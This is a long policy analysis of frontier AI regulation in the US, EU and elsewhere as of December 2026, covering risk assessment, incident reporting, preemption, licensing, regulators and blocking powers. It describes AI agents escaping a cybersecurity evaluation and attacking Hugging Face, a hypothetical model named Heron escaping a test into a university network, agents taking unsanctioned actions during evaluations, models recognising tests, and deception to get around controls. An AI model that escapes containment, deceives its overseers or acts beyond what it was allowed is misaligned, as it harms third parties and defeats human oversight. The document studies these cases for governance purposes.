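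American rules on risk assessment are weakest while a model is still inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A model could help build its successor for most of those three months before the state received anything. The official summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026), describes a similar federal requirement that large developers report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would also cover internal training and use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If such a rule had applied in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to consider in advance what its agents could do during an evaluation, though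 it might still have wrongly concluded that its test environment would contain them.

The EU requires developers to test models with systemic risk, including through adversarial testing, where people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outsiders took part. This lets other experts notice missing or badly designed tests. But a company with no good test for a danger can say so and release the model anyway.

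### Security and incident reports

A company can't recall weights once they are stolen, just as it can't recall weights it has published. The AI Act therefore requires adequate cybersecurity for both the model and the physical equipment that holds it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard. Anthropic has proposed requiring developers to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and staff, test those defences regularly and share details with a government agency on request. Its proposal would also set up channels for reporting distillation to the agency, because distillation doesn't require a break-in.

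Incident reports let officials warn other developers and possible victims. The deadlines differ considerably:

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
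| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

How a law defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control or a theft of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report catastrophic harm, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If no harm has occurred, the developer must report only when a model deceives it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to report most near misses, although regulators need to learn from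 them before anyone dies.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a broader definition. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to report any material loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards, dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The firm adds that a separate House bill would help people report flaws in AI systems voluntarily.

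Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who sees that nobody is monitoring a test may not be protected under SB 53. Such protection is still only a proposal at the federal level. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) says the June draft would prohibit retaliation against people who expose wrongdoing.

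### Liability, insurance and licensing

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. Strict liability removes that requirement. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a revised directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hacked company such as Hugging Face would have to use other laws.

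In the United States, victims mostly depend on existing state law. Crowell & Moring describe two federal bills that would give hacking victims a clearer right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also want AI companies to have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Legislators must decide whether a company that follows every safety rule can still lose a lawsuit. Amodei thinks that should be possible. Rules fall behind the technology, and a company protected from lawsuits by following them would have little reason to fix a danger they didn't cover.

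Compulsory insurance could extend liability beyond what a company can pay. The $10 billion company in the earlier example had a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. It had no financial reason to buy a $1 billion safeguard, because its own expected loss was only $100 million. If it must buy $50 billion of cover and the insurer prices the risk correctly, the premium is $500 million. Removing the risk then saves the company $600 million, made up of the premium and its own expected loss, which is still less than the safeguard costs. The safeguard pays for itself only if the required cover reaches $90 billion. For comparison, the American system for nuclear accidents, which pools money from all reactor operators, covers roughly $16 billion. Insurers would also struggle to price AI risks because they have little data on past losses, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands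 of customers at once.

Under a licensing rule, a company would need approval before training or releasing a model, and would have to show that it met the conditions. Neither American nor EU law requires such a licence for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers but not developers. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that comes closer, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Unlike a reporting duty, licensing could stop a model that nobody has shown to be safe. It could also delay harmless models, and officials would need a standard of proof that current tests may not be able to meet.

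### The competing federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal in Congress. It would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam calls the bill imperfect but a step in the right direction, and says Congress needs a bill that can pass.

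Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill could then lose Republican votes it would need in the Senate.

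Anthropic has put forward three versions of its position in six months. The June framework lists four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse. It would require developers to test models, publish regular reports on their overall risks, pay for independent reviews and maintain strong security.

In October the company gave members of Congress a draft bill based on this framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists similar duties, plus whistleblower protection and incident reports to the Commerce Department. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The list does not include automated AI research.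 Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the draft leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. The high threshold is the more serious problem, because fraud is already a crime.

Amodei's November outline is stricter. Its five principles are:

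1. Companies assess the risks of training, internal use and release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait before they use a new model to build its successor.
5. Models advance only as fast as their safeguards improve.

The October draft covers parts of the first two but, according to Baker Botts, has no waiting period and no link between capability and safeguards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI uses the difference to question Anthropic's sincerity. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that in October he called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the November essay, he pointed out in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the draft is the only federal bill the company has supported, and challenged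 it to say publicly whether it would back a strong bill based on the essay.

Cantwell's six-point framework is based on government standards rather than company plans. *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026) describes enforceable federal safety standards, continuous independent testing and strict accountability for developers. Federal standards would address the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company choose its own thresholds, but officials would have to write good standards for a technology that changes every few months.

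### One model under the rules of December 2026

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It finishes training on 1 December 2026 and plans to sell the model in Europe and the United States. The table shows how SB 53 and the EU AI Act would apply to Heron.

| Stage | Duties in force | What neither law requires |
|---|---|---|
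| Before training | California: publish a safety framework. EU: notify the Commission that the model will exceed 10²⁵ operations | Permission to start |
| Internal use | California: follow the framework and send the state summaries of internal risks | A wait or an outside check before Heron helps to build its successor |
| General release | California: publish a report on the model. EU: test it, reduce systemic risks, secure it and document it | Government approval |
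| Publication of weights | The same duties as for general release | A trial period on the company's own servers first |

WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) that developers must register in New York from November, but the RAISE Act itself does not take effect until January.

The largest gap appears if something goes wrong before release. On 10 December, several copies of Heron escape from a cybersecurity test, enter a Brazilian university's network and copy its research files. Repairs cost $3 million and nobody is hurt. The company finds out two days later.

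This loss of control caused no injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 would require the company to report the escape only if Heron had deceived it to get around its controls and had thereby shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers could argue that Heron exploited a badly configured network and deceived nobody. The European duty to report probably doesn't apply either, because Heron isn't yet on the market and the victim is outside the EU. The university could sue, but only if it notices the intrusion and learns who was responsible. Cantwell's framework would probably require the company to report the escape to American officials.

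The rules leave another gap once the company publishes Heron's weights. Someone retrains the model with 10²² operations to remove its safeguards and puts the new version online. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that threshold is 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 times what this person used. The person therefore doesn't have to test the altered model or tell anyone about it, though criminal law may still punish whoever uses it to cause harm.

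A rival could also avoid California's duties by training a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, even if better methods made the model as capable as Heron. It would still have to follow EU rules if it sold the model in the EU. If it used the model only in its own San Francisco offices, California's duties would not apply, and the EU's very likely wouldn't either.

### Should federal law override state law?

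Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A federal law can act as a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or as a floor, which lets them keep stricter rules. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days and New York required them within 72 hours, New York's deadline would still apply if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

Congress has argued since 2025 about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and tried to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts,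 according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have let states regulate how people use AI but, for three years, frozen their laws on how companies build it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. It barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed.

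Supporters of one national law argue that a company can't easily follow fifty different ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state law. He says experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumes rather than demonstrates.

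At a debate in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict collection of the personal information needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent rules and may withdraw from some states.

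These are good reasons for common rules on products that thousands of businesses sell, but they are much weaker for frontier safety. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and both states use the same compute threshold. A company that can spend billions on training can afford to meet two reporting deadlines, and it can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. The argument would be stronger if many states passed rules that conflicted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had already passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, before the June draft appeared.

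State legislators reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, calls states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches for Congress to copy. He plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He said of the proposed freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI." At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, AI's time horizon would grow about 500-fold in three years.

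Unions and advocacy groups also oppose a federal ceiling on state rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who says state lawmakers have been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. In a coalition letter, ARI (2026) asks the Senate for binding federal standards that leave states free to add their own. At the December debate, the privacy advocate Alan Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts strike down only state rules that directly conflict with federal ones.

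The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Anthropic's June framework divides the work in much the same way, and accepts preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Its October draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei's November outline again favours a floor. For catastrophic risk, the case for a ceiling therefore depends on how strong the federal law is and how quickly officials can update it. A weak ceiling could leave the public worse off than no federal law, because California and New York would lose their existing rules.

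AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December lawmakers still had not agreed on whether to override state law. It quotes an analyst who thinks Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's legislative framework from March. AP lists that framework's subjects as child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, a list that does not include catastrophic risk. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

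## Who would test, license and enforce?

Someone has to check that developers follow the rules, whichever legislature writes them. This work divides into six jobs, which one agency could do alone or several bodies could share.

| Job | People and access needed | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards for tests and safeguards | Scientists who understand frontier models, and results from earlier tests | Authority to write binding rules |
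| Test models | Engineers, computing power, versions of the model without safeguards, and classified data for some weapons tests | A right to see the model early enough |
| Certify private testers | A small staff to inspect testers' methods and finances | Power to grant and withdraw licences |
| Approve or block a model | Officials who can judge the test results | Power to forbid a release or order a withdrawal, subject to appeal |
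| Investigate incidents | Computer forensics specialists, system logs and interviews with staff | Power to demand evidence and stop a company from deleting it |
| Punish breaches | Lawyers and investigators | Power to impose fines or ask a court for them |

Some roles work badly when one institution combines them. An agency that approves a model and later investigates an accident involving it has to examine its own decision. A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill for access may hesitate to recommend a fine.

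### How officials approve an aircraft

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that governments regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft in the United States. Models would have to pass technical tests, and officials could block or reverse the release of one that failed. The FAA's process for a new airliner runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design. The FAA settles which published safety standards apply and writes special conditions for features that the standards didn't foresee.
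2. The two sides agree how the company will show that it meets each standard, for example by calculation, a ground test or a test flight.
3. The company runs the tests. FAA engineers check the results, or authorised company employees do so on the agency's behalf, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft.
4. The FAA issues the type certificate if the design meets the standards.
5. The factory then needs a production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.
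6. Manufacturers and airlines report faults once the aircraft is in service. The FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

The FAA says that a new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years to certify. Frontier developers replace their leading models every few months and change filters and tools in between. An AI regulator would therefore have to decide which changes need a new check. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposed federal framework, asks for clear thresholds for this decision but doesn't suggest any.

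Aircraft certification also depends on standards that engineers can test. An airliner's wing, for example, must hold for three seconds without breaking under 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique of the OpenAI proposal, that there is no accepted way to measure loss of human control over AI or recursive self-improvement. Models are also harder to test than wings because some can recognise a test and behave differently.

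Frontier AI also has few developers, roughly five by Khan's count. Aviation regulators could learn from decades of accidents across many manufacturers and airlines, whereas an AI regulator would have a handful of cases and would depend on the same few companies for expertise. But the small number makes it practical for officials to examine every developer themselves.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

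Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the safety checking on its behalf. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. A congressional investigation in 2020 found cases where authorised employees knew of safety concerns but did not tell the agency. Congress then gave the FAA more control over which employees do this work and barred manufacturers from interfering with them.

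The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer. It failed here because the company altered a critical part after officials had reviewed it, and the people best placed to notice worked for the company. An AI regulator that relies on other people's checks would have to hear about such changes quickly. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and report any material change within four business days.

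### The comparison with drugs

Drug regulation starts before a drug is sold. An American company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The company usually tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to several hundred patients, and then on up to several thousand. It must prove to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to justify its July cybersecurity evaluation before the agents started.

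The comparison's weakness is that the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, while a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, considers this decisive. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that a single licensing body could deal with such a broad range of risks, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology. He would leave much of the checking to private organisations. To address the breadth of risks, Anthropic would limit compulsory tests to the four dangers in its June framework. That makes the job smaller, but two of the four, loss of control and automated AI research, are the hardest to measure.

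### The public bodies that exist

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It studies whether people can keep control of AI models and how the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone, so it tests what developers agree to share. Its findings on GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out only after the rollout had begun.

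Public testers can also cause accidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the British institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. A government laboratory therefore needs containment at least as good as it would demand of a company.

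The American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department and has also relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Earlier in 2026 it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and OpenAI was asking Congress to make it a permanent institution with clear legal authority. Its position was weak that summer. According to Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, senior officials fired a new director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic within days of his appointment. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Claude Mythos Preview appeared and could not communicate with other agencies.

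An executive order from June told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a system in which developers would let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026). The White House later said it would keep the framework secret. OpenAI had wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to lead this work, as SiliconANGLE reports in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). An intelligence agency has the classified knowledge that some tests require. But De Mooy argues that the government could keep its test methods secret and still publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it has done for decades with export rules on encryption.

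Hiring is a bigger obstacle than funding. Khan calculates that the House draft from June implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Running tests takes far less computing power than training a model, so she expects the main costs to be secure facilities and specialists, whom AI companies can pay much more than a government agency can. Many recruits would come from those companies and might return to them, so the agency would need rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

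The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, only some of whom worked on the safety of frontier models. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine developers that don't comply, but they don't need its approval before they release a model.

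### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models that companies build abroad. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 "AI middle powers", jurisdictions, including the EU, that influence how people use AI but host no frontier developer. They read the original laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and coded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. If a jurisdiction had no provision on any of these subjects, they checked the absence and recorded it as a finding. The figures describe the position on 30 July 2026 and come from a working paper, so they may change.

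Sixteen of the 20 had provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required any developer to have its model evaluated. Four in five of the public bodies identified had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found.

These governments cannot license or tax a foreign developer, but they can set conditions for selling in their markets. The paper describes a disagreement about how much such conditions affect what developers do elsewhere. A developer might write extra risk assessments for European customers and sell the same model everywhere else without them. But if a rule requires changes to the model, selling one safer version everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining two. Binding evaluation duties in several large markets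 would therefore matter most if they led developers to change their models as well as their paperwork.

### Who pays private checkers, and who chooses them?

Private evaluators could do some of the work that governments don't yet have the staff to do. Two California bills from 2025, neither of which became law that year, show how a state might organise them. Under SB 813, as introduced, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

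In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) calls the search for a lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping". It suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund or the government could pay the evaluators. The framework presents these measures as options, and its basic requirement is only that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company.

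The evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report unredacted, have access to the developer's most capable models and receive answers to reasonable questions. In a published review, it would then say whether it agrees with the developer's conclusions and whether the developer had good reasons for its redactions. It could publish its concerns as long as it did not reveal confidential information. If METR had published its October study of Anthropic on these terms, readers would at least have learned whether METR thought Anthropic's redactions were justified.

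Khan questions the need for a private industry of assessors. Governments usually rely on one when they have too many products to inspect themselves, but here they would have only five developers to assess. Government assessors would also avoid the conflict of interest of a company paying its own auditor, and could work directly with classified data. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessors could be reasonable, because the number of assessments may grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally. ARI would start with government assessors and gradually hand work to approved private ones as a healthy market develops, while officials keep the authority to act if the private assessors fail.

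A third design copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers must join and pay for. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says he proposed an AI version in April and Google adopted the structure two months later. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration could soon agree on this design. Such a body could offer higher salaries than a ministry and update its rules faster. But FINRA can expel one of its more than 3,000 member firms without much effect on the market. An AI body with five large members would find it much harder to expel one, especially if that member paid a fifth of its budget.

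*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. If five companies shared losses equally, a $10 billion accident at one would cost each of the others $2 billion, so they would have a reason to insist on precautions. This is a better incentive than an audit fee, but as with other insurance, the largest possible losses exceed what the companies could pay.

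### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester usually has a few weeks with a finished model. An embedded evaluator could watch how a company sets up a risky test, read its internal warnings and ask engineers what they plan to do next. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act would place such evaluators in frontier laboratories and that OpenAI supports the bill.

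According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet given their promised embedded evaluators full access. The closest published example of such access is METR's study of Anthropic, in which the company decided what the public could read.

Miranda Bogen, who worked on responsible AI at Meta and now leads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that access is enough. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". If an embedded evaluator had noticed in early July that OpenAI's test environment was insecure, but could report only to OpenAI, managers could have carried on because of the release schedule. A right to alert a regulator directly would help, as long as the regulator could order a halt and the company couldn't dismiss the evaluator for using that right.

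### Investigating incidents

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. The board has about 400 staff and can demand evidence, but it cannot write or enforce rules. Because it is separate from the FAA, it is free to criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Its investigations are meant to prevent future accidents rather than establish who should pay.

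AI has no equivalent public board. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. A public board could have started investigating as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and could have ordered every major developer to preserve its logs. The board might have learned whose agents were responsible before OpenAI did, which was four days after the disclosure. It could also have compared the attack with Anthropic's breaches, which involved similar mistakes in setting up tests.

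Authorities that punish companies have become involved instead. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the attack. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* says that California's attorney general is suing the company. Courts can force a company to produce evidence, but a company facing damages has good reason to volunteer as little as possible.

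Any investigator also needs to hear about incidents. Khan says that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covers. For models with published weights, there may be nobody to report an incident, because the developer can't see how people use them.

### The power to block a model

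The American government has already taken a frontier model off the market without a law designed for this. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Fable returned to the public on 30 June, after 18 days.

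Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had confirmed Amazon's findings. Ball describes the result as licensing in practice, under requirements that nobody knew, including the officials in charge. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would also handle competition and data protection, while Rasser proposes a narrower agency that would conduct AI security reviews and have its own emergency powers. Cato reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who helps lead the White House task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again if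 a company didn't cooperate.

The leading American developers disagree about whether a regulator should have this power. OpenAI's June framework would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but the agency's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". It would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide for itself whether to deploy. OpenAI says a single gatekeeper would be undesirable. Federal agencies would refuse to use unevaluated models on government systems, which would give developers a commercial reason to take part. Khan compares the arrangement to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure requirement. She thinks it is workable for most purposes but weakest against catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

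The framework also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline. Suppose the agency has one team, each evaluation takes 30 days and the deadline is also 30 days. The team could evaluate 12 models a year, enough for five developers that release two each. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models within ten days of one another in November. If they had submitted those models that close together, the team would have finished one in time, and the other two could have been released before they were evaluated. The agency would need enough staff for its busiest month, or the law could grant it a short extension, as Khan suggests.

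Anthropic's June framework offers legislators several ways to block or deter a model. Officials could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not published the required documents or completed the required evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in use.

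The agency could seek fines, forbid the developer to release further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, with a faster procedure for emergencies. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but if the evaluator had done its work properly and still missed a danger, officials who knew about the danger could do nothing under these rules.

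In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's October draft bill then set a much higher bar for government action.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What officials could do about a dangerous model |
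|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
| American export controls | In force, used in June | Require a licence to provide it to foreigners |
| OpenAI's June framework | Company proposal | Recommend safeguards |
| Anthropic's June framework | Company proposal | Fine the developer, block further releases or restrict use, possibly only through a court |
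| Anthropic's October draft | Company proposal | Block it if it poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| California governor's plan | Recommendations to the legislature | Order a shutdown in an emergency |

The Californian plan goes further than the others on internal use. Wiblin, who campaigns for it, says it would have independent evaluators continuously oversee every major AI company and let the state limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing, because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. California could hire private evaluators but would still lack the classified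 information that some weapons tests need.

Most of these powers concern a model's release, so they would not have stopped the July attack. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that constraints can cover development as well as deployment, in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, a rule could require that agents in a risky internal test have no route to the open internet, which an inspector can check before the test starts.

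Even a well-designed block only delays the spread of AI capabilities. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* estimated in the summer that Chinese developers, whose best models mostly have open weights, would need months or at most a year to catch up with Mythos. It also warned that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would suddenly increase what everyone else could do. A short block with a specific purpose, such as giving hospitals time to repair a security flaw, is easier to defend than one with no end date.

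## What would have to be agreed between countries?

If the United States blocks a dangerous model, the block works only until a developer in another country publishes a similar one. National law can still do a great deal without international agreement. Nearly all the leading developers are American, so Congress could require them to contain their tests, wait before building a successor model and report accidents. Every country can repair its own hospital software, set conditions for selling AI in its market and make developers pay for damage on its territory.

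No country can pass a law that slows a rival abroad. If American developers had to wait 90 days between models, Chinese ones could use the time to catch up. A government also can't recall weights that a foreign company has published, and it may never hear about an accident that began in another country's laboratory. OpenAI was slow to tell even Australia, an American ally, about the Medicare intrusion. Failing to report such an incident would be more dangerous between the United States and China, because a government that found foreign AI agents in its power grid might mistake them for an attack.

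Some of these problems call for much harder agreements than others. Countries give up little by promising to warn each other about accidents, and both sides usually gain by keeping the promise. But a country that keeps a limit on training while its rival cheats may lose its lead for good, so governments are unlikely to accept such a limit unless they can check that others keep it.

### Four kinds of international institution

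*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues including Dafoe and Bengio, outlines four bodies that could each do a different part of this work.

| Institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on what AI can do and how dangerous it is | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The science is young, and governments may politicise it |
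| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's civil aviation and atomic energy agencies | Important states may stay out, and standards may lag behind the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Wider access can spread dangerous abilities too |
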